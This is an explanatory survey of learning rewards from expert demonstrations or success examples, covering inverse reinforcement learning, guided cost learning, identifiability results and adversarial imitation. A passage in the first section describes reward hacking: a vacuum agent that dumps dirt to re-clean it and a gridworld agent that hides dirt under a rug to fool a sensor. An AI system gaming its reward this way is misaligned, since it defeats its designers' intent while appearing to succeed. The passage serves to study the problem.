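# Specifying a reward by examples of success instead of expert demonstrations

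## Rewards, demonstrations and examples of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, its surroundings change, and a formula called the reward function assigns a number to the result. Over many attempts, the program moves towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the aim as maximising the expected sum of rewards. This assumes that somebody has already written the reward function, and *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) points out that the theory offers little practical guidance on how to write one. A robot in a kitchen, unlike a chess program, has no rules that supply a reward.

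Researchers have looked for ways to specify a task with data. In the older approach, an expert does the task while the learner records it, and the learner then either copies the expert or infers what reward the expert seemed to be pursuing. A newer approach needs only pictures of the finished job, such as a mug on its coaster or a book on the shelf. The two approaches require different things of the person specifying the task, and they leave the learner different amounts of freedom in how to do it.

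### The basic terms

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a real robot arm to push a mug across a table onto a coaster, using camera images of the table.

The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, here the positions of the mug, the coaster and the arm. The robot has only its camera image, and Singh and colleagues treat that image as the state. The *action* $a_t$ is the movement the robot commands at that step. The *dynamics* $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the probability of each next state; a push near the rim may tip the mug over instead of sliding it. The learner usually does not know the dynamics and has to learn about them by acting. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's rule for choosing actions, and it assigns a probability to every action in every state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states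 and actions in one attempt at the task.

The *reward* $r(s,a)$ might be 1 at every step when the mug is on the coaster and 0 otherwise. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 received after a hundred steps counts as about 0.37, so the robot scores higher if it places the mug sooner. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$.

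The *occupancy measure* needs a little more care. It records how often a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Up to that constant, the expected discounted reward is the average of $r$ under $\mu^{\pi}$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same expected reward. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also restates the standard result that each occupancy measure over states and actions belongs to exactly one policy. The probability that this policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ is the share of the pair $(s,a)$ divided by the share of the state $s$. A learner that reproduces an expert's occupancy measure over states and actions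 has therefore reproduced the expert's policy. The occupancy measure over states alone may not determine the policy, because different pushes can take a mug through the same places.

Most of the methods that learn from demonstrations or success examples use a variant called *maximum entropy reinforcement learning*, which rewards the policy for staying random as well as for earning reward:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, \alpha H_{\pi}(s_t) + r(s_t,a_t) \,\big]$$

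Here $H_{\pi}(s)$ is the entropy of the policy in state $s$, the expected value of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. For a finite set of actions, it is zero if the policy always picks the same action and largest if it picks all of them equally often. The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. For a single choice with no later consequences, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. If one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, the policy takes the better action 73 per cent of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and practically always at $\alpha = 0.1$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one.

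Suppose a bowl stands between the mug and the coaster, and the robot can go round either side equally well. The ordinary objective gives the same score to a policy that always goes left and one that alternates, while the maximum entropy objective gives a higher score to the one that alternates. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) lists among the advantages of this objective that the policy can keep several near-optimal behaviours, and that it explores more widely while abandoning clearly unpromising actions. But the entropy term only spreads the policy over behaviour that the reward already rates highly. If the reward favours the left side of the bowl, most of the added variety will be in how the robot passes on the left.

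### Why people learn rewards from data

In a simulator the reward for the mug takes one line of code, because the program can look up the mug's coordinates. A camera image contains only pixels, so researchers have usually added instruments. Singh and colleagues list thermal cameras for tracking liquids, motion capture and purpose-built vision systems for tracking objects, and accelerometers for telling whether a door is open. Every new task needs its own apparatus, and ordinary homes have none of it. Adding instruments also somewhat defeats the purpose of learning from raw images, which was to avoid having to build a separate perception system first.

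Some results barely register in sensor readings. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it away. Its gripper can close without holding the cup, and it can complete every washing motion without getting the cup clean. Driving instead has too many things to score. The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* gives the example of setting by hand exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

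Even a reward that someone has managed to write down may be the wrong one. The standard example is a vacuum cleaner. Russell and Norvig (1995) note in a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence* that a clever agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up quickly. *Intelligent Agents*, the corresponding chapter of a later edition, has the version people now repeat, in which the machine cleans up the dirt, dumps it on the floor and cleans it up again. The chapter recommends scoring what one wants in the environment, here a clean floor, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave.

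The textbook's advice to reward a clean floor is good and rules out the dumping trick, but an agent can still hide dirt under a rug. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Its reward came from a simple sensor that counted the squares that did not look dirty, which is roughly how a machine would measure the textbook's clean floor. After 500 training episodes, the agent scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor and had put nothing in the bin. Over twenty random layouts, a hand-coded policy that put the dirt in the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and one that covered it averaged 24, so the scores barely distinguished cleaning from hiding dirt.

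This is a small experiment. Osei put the gap there on purpose, trained on one fixed layout, and published tallies that disagree by one square. It is evidence that ordinary training will find such a gap where one exists, but it doesn't show how common the gaps are. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the vacuum cleaner as a case of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The general difficulty remains, because the obvious defence would require the designer to foresee every trick and penalise it beforehand. Learning the reward from data relieves the designer of that job, but it may not remove the gaps. Fu and colleagues warn that a learner can exploit a learned reward just as it exploits a hand-written one.

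### What a person can supply

Four kinds of data recur in this literature. They run from a complete record of the expert's behaviour down to one photograph.

| Kind of data | What the person must be able to do | Information about means | Information about ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with actions | Do the task through the robot's own body, by remote control or by guiding its arm | The action the expert took in every state the expert visited | Implicit: the trajectory normally finishes in a good state, but nothing marks that state as the purpose |
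| Demonstrations without actions | Do the task in front of a camera or tracker, possibly with a different body | The order of states on the way, without the commands that produced them | Implicit, as with recorded actions |
| A set of success examples | Recognise the finished task, and arrange it or find pictures of it | None | A range of acceptable results, which lets the learner see what may vary |
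| A single goal image | Produce or find one picture of the finished task | None | One acceptable result, with no hint of which details matter |

Demonstrations with recorded actions, in the first row, are the most demanding. Guiding a robot's arm by hand or steering it with a controller is slow and unnatural for most people, and Singh and colleagues count this among the main objections to learning from demonstrations. The recorded actions are also useful only to a learner with the same body. Burnwal and colleagues state that the expert and learner must share the same set of actions and the same dynamics. For example, a robot with a low top speed cannot learn from the recorded commands of a fast one.

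If demonstrations leave out the actions, a person can demonstrate with their own hands, or one robot can demonstrate for another whose joints have more friction. But each demonstration still records a particular sequence of states, which the learner may be unable to follow exactly.

Providing examples of success takes a different kind of ability from demonstrating a task, because recognising a good result is often much easier than producing one. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) notes that the person need not know how to solve the task under the learner's conditions. Someone can use two arms to set up the scene for a one-armed robot, or search the internet for suitable pictures. In the running example, a person who has never used the robot's controls puts the mug on the coaster by hand, takes a photograph, moves things slightly and takes another.

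A photograph of success requires someone to have achieved the desired state, or at least to be able to fake it convincingly. This is easy with mugs and books. For a task that nobody has ever completed, there may be no photographs to collect, and being able to recognise success in the abstract does not help much.

The learner needs a set of examples because with only one goal image, the problem becomes goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the learner must reach a given state. If the handle points left in the only image, the learner cannot tell whether that matters. Twenty images with the handle in twenty positions show that it doesn't.

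### Copying actions, inferring a reward, matching visited states

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The learner makes the expert's actions as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded state-action pairs. It needs no reward and no practice in the environment. Imitation of this general kind has become a dominant technique for sequential tasks, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

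Its weakness is that mistakes compound. If the robot nudges the mug slightly off the expert's line, the camera shows a scene that is not in the data. The next action is then more of a guess, so the scene after that is even less like the data. A policy with an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each step completes a hundred-step task without an error only 37 per cent of the time. *Action Chunking* describes these compounding errors as fairly benign when states and actions are discrete. For continuous movements, like those of a robot arm, it cites a 2025 result that no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out exponential growth of the error. The standard remedy, which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes, is DAgger: run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right action in the states it reached, add the answers to the data and train again. This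 helps, but it requires even more work from the expert.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same record to infer a reward under which the expert's behaviour makes sense, then trains a policy on that reward. The argument for inferring a reward first goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient. A robot with a different arm, for example, could use the same reward to learn its own movements. But many rewards fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits every behaviour, because all policies then do equally well.

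Other methods try to match the learner's occupancy measure to the expert's. Adversarial imitation does this with a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's data from the learner's and whose output serves as the reward. Because the learner practises in the environment, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. On real hardware, though, practice takes time, equipment and human help with resets, and Gao and colleagues add that a failed attempt may break something.

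Success examples can be used in more than one way because they do not determine the objective. Suppose nine in ten photographs show the mug's handle pointing left. A learner that tries to match the photographs should leave the handle pointing left nine times in ten, while one that tries to maximize the probability of success may leave it pointing whichever way is easiest. Fu and colleagues' VICE trains a reward from success examples. Eysenbach and colleagues' recursive classification skips the separate reward and predicts future success directly.

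In the example of the bowl in the middle of the table, suppose the expert always went round it on the left. A cloned policy goes left because it copies the recorded actions. A learner that matches the expert's states also has to spend its time on the left, but it may use different pushes to get there. With an inferred reward, the path depends on whether the reward is for reaching the coaster or for following the expert's route. Photographs of mugs on coasters don't favour either side, and if the bowl is missing from them or goes unnoticed, nothing discourages the robot from pushing it onto the floor. Which combinations of data and objective let a learner choose its own way to the coaster, and which of those ways would the person have refused?

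## Inferring a reward from expert trajectories: inverse reinforcement learning and guided cost learning

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a learner has recordings of an expert pushing the mug onto the coaster thirty times and has to work out which reward the expert was pursuing. Ng and Russell posed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They started with the easiest version, in which there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the learner knows both the dynamics and the expert's entire policy, which is optimal.

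Even then, the answer is not unique. Call the expert's action in each state $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state. The Gradient reproduces the condition that Ng and Russell proved. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

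The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the expert collects from that state onwards. So the condition requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would reach.

Suppose a table has only two states, mug on the coaster and mug off it. The expert's action always ends with the mug on the coaster, and the only other action always ends with it off. The condition then reduces to $R_{\text{on}} \ge R_{\text{off}}$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 1 and 0.99, 1000 and −1000, and 0 and 0. These differences matter once the robot also faces another penalty, such as one for the energy used in pushing. A robot with rewards of 1 and 0 may then still push the mug onto the coaster when one with rewards of 1 and 0.99 would leave it where it is.

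The ambiguity is worse if the reward can also depend on the action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that one can give any positive reward to the expert's action in each state and zero to all other actions. This reward accounts for everything the expert did but contains no information about mugs or coasters.

Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and used two heuristics to pick one reward from the many. They preferred rewards that made the expert's action much better than the next best one, and capped the size of the reward so that this gap could not grow without limit. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best reward under both heuristics. The heuristics are sensible, but they come from the designer rather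 than the expert's behaviour.

### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng found that a learner can do without the true reward if it only needs to perform as well as the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the right-hand lane. Each policy then has a list of *feature expectations*, the discounted totals of every feature over an episode:

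$$\Phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

The policy's expected reward is $w \cdot \Phi(\pi)$. If the learner's totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then its expected reward is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every set of weights whose absolute values add up to at most one. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the right weights.

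Their algorithm starts with a random policy. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy to maximize the reward those weights define. It adds this policy to the collection and repeats the search, stopping when no weights give the expert a margin above $\epsilon$. The designer can then inspect the collection and pick a policy, or let the learner choose at random among several policies at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's.

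Abbeel and Ng tried this in a simulated car on a motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each. The styles included a nice driver who avoided collisions and a nasty one who hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies qualitatively reproduced all five styles, and the recovered weights mostly made sense. For example, the weight on collisions was −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one. In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting any in front. The recovered weight on collisions was +0.009, which would imply a slight preference for collisions if interpreted as the driver's motive.

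The theory does not protect against this. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee covers the learner's performance, not the weights. The guarantee also depends on the features. If there is no feature for pedestrians, the learner can match the expert's total on every feature and still treat pedestrians quite differently.

### The maximum entropy model

Many different policies have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing between them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy among those matching the expert's totals. This distribution spreads its probability as evenly as the totals allow, so it favours one trajectory over another only where matching the totals requires it.

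Write $\tau$ for a trajectory and $c_\theta(\tau)$ for its cost, which is its total reward with the sign reversed. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers the learner can adjust, such as the feature weights. When the dynamics are deterministic, the maximum entropy distribution is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau} e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}$$

The *normalising constant* $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal costs are equally likely, and each additional unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. If there are only two trajectories, with costs 1 and 3, the expert takes the lower-cost one 88 per cent of the time. For dynamics with some randomness, Ziebart and colleagues also multiply by the transition probabilities. This approximation assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

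Under this model, a cost of zero everywhere makes every trajectory equally likely, so this degenerate solution now fits only an expert who acts at random. The model also allows for occasional mistakes by the expert, because high-cost trajectories are unlikely but not impossible.

To fit the cost, the learner makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. With $N$ demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, it minimises

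$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(\tau_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log Z$$

The first term falls as the demonstrations get cheaper. The second rises if other trajectories get cheaper too, which prevents the learner from simply making everything cheap. The derivative of the second term is

$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{\tau} e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}\left(-\frac{\partial c_\theta(\tau)}{\partial \theta}\right) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\partial c_\theta(\tau)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

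Adding the two parts gives the gradient:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial c_\theta(\tau_i)}{\partial \theta} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\partial c_\theta(\tau)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

Each step against the gradient lowers the cost of what the expert did and raises the cost of what the current model predicts the expert would do. Learning stops when the two averages agree. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the averages agree exactly when the model's feature totals equal the expert's, so this procedure also matches features. With deterministic dynamics and such a cost, the problem is convex, so the learner cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

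Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to taxis in Pittsburgh. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 drivers and represented the road network with more than 300,000 road segments, described by features such as speed limit and number of lanes. They then gave the model the start and end of trips it had not been trained on. The route it rated most likely shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver had taken. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72.4 per cent. The best competing method achieved 77.7 per cent, so the model's improvement over it was small, though statistically significant.

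### Estimating the normalising constant

Computing $Z$ requires a sum over every possible trajectory, which the structure of road maps makes manageable. Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination, computing each road segment's contribution from those of its neighbours, so they did not have to list the routes one by one. They also considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes.

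We have no such map for a robot arm. In one of the tasks below, 32 numbers describe the state. Dividing each into ten levels would give $10^{32}$ states, too many for a table. The learner doesn't know the dynamics either. Earlier methods also had to solve the control problem again for every candidate cost, which is impractical if solving it once takes hours on a real robot.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated $Z$ from trajectories that the robot actually performs. Let $q(\tau)$ be the probability, or probability density, with which the robot's current policy produces the trajectory $\tau$. After $M$ attempts, the estimate is

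$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others. The ratios are called *importance weights*.

Return to the two trajectories with costs 1 and 3. The true constant is $e^{-1} + e^{-3} \approx 0.418$. Suppose the policy produces the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, so their weights are $e^{-1}/0.8 \approx 0.460$ and $e^{-3}/0.2 \approx 0.249$. If the robot happens to perform each once, then

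$$\hat{Z} \approx \frac{0.460 + 0.249}{2} \approx 0.354$$

This is too low because the high-cost trajectory made up half the sample instead of a fifth. But the estimator is correct on average, because its expectation is $0.8 \times 0.460 + 0.2 \times 0.249$, where the probabilities cancel to leave exactly $e^{-1} + e^{-3}$. The gradient uses the same weights to average over the model's predictions. In this sample, the high-cost trajectory gets 35 per cent of the weight, although its true probability is 12 per cent.

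The estimate $\hat{Z}$ is right on average, but with a bad policy it can be far off. If the robot performed the low-cost trajectory only 1 per cent of the time, a set of ten attempts would miss it about 90 per cent of the time, and $\hat{Z}$ would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.418. When the low-cost trajectory did appear, its weight would be nearly 37. The best possible policy produces each trajectory in proportion to $e^{-c}$, which here means 88 per cent for the low-cost trajectory and 12 per cent for the other. Both weights then equal 0.418, so even a single attempt gives the exact answer.

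Guided cost learning therefore improves the sampler as it learns the cost. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a few trajectories, five per round in the simulated experiments.
2. Add them to the trajectories from earlier rounds.
3. Adjust the cost with the gradient above, using the demonstrations for the expert's average and the weighted samples for the model's.
4. Improve the policy under the new cost, with a limit on how much it may change in one round.

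The fourth step minimises expected cost minus entropy. The ideal solution samples trajectories with probability proportional to $e^{-c}$, so the policy that does the task best under the current cost is also the best sampler for estimating $Z$. The policy and the cost improve together, as they do in adversarial imitation.

When batches were small, Finn and colleagues had to include the demonstrations among the samples used for $\hat{Z}$. Otherwise, no sample resembled the demonstrations, so the learner could keep reducing their cost without increasing the estimate, which often happened in practice. They also penalised costs that changed abruptly along a trajectory, and costs that failed to fall steadily as a demonstration proceeded. The second penalty assumes that the task is to reach some final state and that the expert is always getting closer to it, which would be a poor assumption for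 a task like patrolling a building.

### What guided cost learning achieved

Finn and colleagues ran three simulated tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on a known cost. The main text gives the number of demonstrations as 20 to 32, while the appendix gives 40 for steering and 20 for each of the other tasks. The baselines were relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning and path integral inverse reinforcement learning, two earlier methods that also use samples but do not improve the sampler. The paper plots distance from the goal and gives no success rates for these tasks. Guided cost learning generally performed better than the baselines in these plots. Additional samples mostly did not help the baselines, because all their samples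 came from the same distribution.

The real-world experiments used the PR2, a two-armed research robot. A person gave the demonstrations by guiding its arm by hand, 25 to 30 per task according to the main text, or 20 and 30 according to the appendix. In the first task, the robot had to put a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. Finn and colleagues had tried a hand-written cost function, but the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. In the second task, the robot had to pour 15 almonds from one cup into another, using a camera to locate the target cup. The pouring score is the percentage of almonds that ended up in the target cup.

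| Task and form of the cost | Relative entropy baseline | Policy learned together with the cost | New policy trained afterwards on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, simpler affine cost | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The method used 90 robot trajectories to learn the plate task, while the baseline used 100 and never succeeded. The last column matters more than this comparison for the argument that a reward is the most transferable description of a task. The learned cost transferred to new plate positions, but in the pouring task, a new policy trained on the learned cost got only about a third of the almonds into the cup, compared with 85 per cent for the policy that had learned alongside the cost.

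Finn and colleagues explain that the learned costs account for the demonstrations only near the trajectories the robot has tried. For hard tasks, they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This works, but it gives up much of the reason for inferring a reward. They also tried to learn a cost from image pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined for this to work.

### What demonstrations can and cannot identify

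Better sampling would not have removed all of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues assume that the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly and that the policy is optimal under the maximum entropy objective with temperature $\alpha$. Choose any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. They prove that the reward

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

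makes the expert's policy $\pi$ optimal, and that $v(s)$ is then the value of state $s$. Every choice of $v$ gives a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers, the policy fixes 300 of them, and 100 remain free.

The expert's choices reflect both the immediate reward and future prospects, and the policy alone does not separate the two. If the robot nudges the mug to the left, the reward might be for the nudge itself or for a position that makes the coaster easier to reach. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the extreme case, $r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which rewards the learner for doing whatever the expert usually did. Behavioural cloning maximises the same logarithm over the recorded actions, so one valid solution to the inverse problem amounts to copying the expert.

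All these rewards lead to the same policy in the original environment, but they can lead to different policies when the dynamics change. The last term of the formula uses the original transition probabilities to average $v$ over the places each push used to lead. On a more slippery table, the same push leads elsewhere, so the terms in $v$ no longer cancel.

More varied demonstrations can help. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two experts with the same reward determine that reward up to an added constant, which doesn't change the best policy, if the experts' discount factors or dynamics differ in the right way. In principle, a person could push the mug on two tables with different surfaces. Two nearly identical tables would help little, because small errors in estimating the policies could produce large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple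 experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test, based on the rank of a matrix, for whether two experts are enough when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has described the ambiguity more precisely but has not removed it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one of the compatible rewards and gives guarantees for estimating it from limited data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier identifiability results from finite state and action spaces to much more general ones, including continuous spaces. These results make the estimation problem well defined, but the reward is still selected by convention and may not be the one the expert had in mind.

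### When the expert does not fit the model

All of this assumes that the expert behaves as the model assumes. The maximum entropy model allows for random slips, which are less likely the more reward they lose, but not for systematic habits. Suppose a person pushes the mug very slowly for fear of tipping it over. A model that treats the expert as indifferent to risk may be able to fit this behavior only with a reward for moving slowly. A robot trained on that reward would also push the mug slowly, even if its arm were much steadier and the caution unnecessary.

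*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists several known mismatches of this kind. Most methods assume that people discount the future by the same factor at each step, but behavioural research suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic, steep at first and then more gradual. Most methods also assume that people are indifferent to risk, but people are often sensitive to it. The paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the human caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

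One could also try to learn the model of the expert, but behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's aims from their competence. For example, an expert who perfectly maximises a reward acts exactly like one who perfectly minimises its negative. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved impossibility results for learning aims and competence together from the same data, showing that a preference for the simplest joint explanation always admits degenerate solutions. Inferring the reward therefore requires some information beyond the demonstrations, such as an assumption that the expert is reasonably good at the task.

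How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate note that for imitation, the inferred reward need not match the expert's intentions, as long as it helps the learner imitate. The mug-pushing robot may do fine with an inaccurate reward if it stays at the same table, but it needs a more accurate one to work somewhere new or improve on the expert.

### Language models

Some of these difficulties disappear when the task is to generate text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or fragment of a word, and the dynamics append it to the text. Answers written by people can serve as demonstrations. They are usually used for supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning, but researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to them.

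Because appending text works the same way everywhere, the free function $v$ does less harm here. Without discounting, its terms cancel over a complete answer, except for one at the start and one at the end. If finished answers have no further value, the remaining term depends only on the prompt, so it cannot change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. The rest of the reward is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the probability that the expert writes that answer. Under the maximum entropy model, the inferred reward therefore ranks the answers to a prompt by how likely the expert is to write them. A learner can find the expert's most likely answer this way, but to prefer an answer that the expert would hardly ever write, it needs further information or a restriction on the form of the reward.

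Developers more commonly learn rewards for language models from comparisons. A person reads two answers, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one, and the standard model of that choice is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

This has the same form as the maximum entropy model with only two trajectories, so the normalising constant has two terms and can be computed exactly. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison also includes a rejected answer, and people can prefer an answer that they could not have written. But the learned reward still reflects the systematic habits of the people making the comparisons. If they tend to choose the longer answer whatever its quality, the reward will favour length.

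## Matching the expert with a discriminator: adversarial imitation and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

People who use inverse reinforcement learning often want the reward only as a means to a robot that does the task, and they judge the method by how well the robot does it. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, therefore asked whether a learner could learn the policy directly, without first learning a cost function. Their method, GAIL, does this with a discriminator. Later researchers changed the discriminator so that it also yields a reward.

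### Imitation as matching occupancy measures

Ho and Ermon first worked out where the longer route leads. Suppose the learner fits a cost by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where the cost may be any function of state and action, and then trains a policy on that cost. Write $\mu^E$ for the expert's occupancy measure and $H(\pi)$ for the policy's total discounted entropy. Apart from a scaling factor in the cost, the two stages together solve

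$$\max_{c}\,\min_{\pi}\;\Big[\sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\big(\mu^{\pi}(s,a)-\mu^{E}(s,a)\big) - H(\pi)\Big]$$

The maximisation finds a cost under which the expert beats every other policy by as much as possible, and the minimisation finds the best policy under that cost.

Suppose the learner spends 12 per cent of its time pushing the mug along the edge of the table, while the expert spends 2 per cent. Each unit added to the cost of those pushes then adds 0.1 to the difference between the learner's average cost and the expert's. Because the cost can grow without limit, so can the difference, unless the learner visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. Ho and Ermon prove that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with these same visit frequencies, known as the expert's occupancy measure.

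Exact matching is impractical, though. Thirty recordings of a mug cover a tiny part of the possible images and arm movements, and a learner that had to match them exactly could never do anything they didn't show. Ho and Ermon allow approximate matches instead. They show that each way of penalising extreme cost functions corresponds to a way of measuring the distance between two occupancy measures. For example, if the cost must be a weighted sum of given features, the learner ends up matching feature totals, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. This scales to large problems, but it generally fails to reproduce the expert's behaviour unless someone has chosen the features very carefully. Ho and Ermon wanted a distance that a learner could estimate from samples and that would be zero only for a perfect match.

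### Training against a discriminator

They took it from generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014 for generating data such as images. One network, the generator, produces images, while the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs. The generator improves by making its images harder to tell apart from the photographs. In GAIL, the policy is the generator, and the expert's recorded state-action pairs take the place of the photographs. If $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, the objective is

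$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{E}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy. (Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the learner, but the method is the same.)

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\mu^{E}(s,a)}{\mu^{E}(s,a)+\mu^{\pi}(s,a)}$$

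The policy's reward is $-\log(1-D)$. If a certain push makes up 3 per cent of the expert's behaviour and 1 per cent of the learner's, then $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39, which encourages the learner to push that way more often. If the learner's share rises to 3 per cent, $D$ falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69. At 9 per cent, $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. With the best discriminator, the objective without its entropy term equals, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's and learner's occupancy measures, which is zero only if the two are identical.

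In practice, the learner does not train the discriminator to perfection before improving the policy. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that it separates these recordings from the expert's a little better.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ and improve the policy on it.

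Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the third step. TRPO is a reinforcement learning method that limits how far one update may change the policy. Without the limit, noise in the estimates could change the policy too much.

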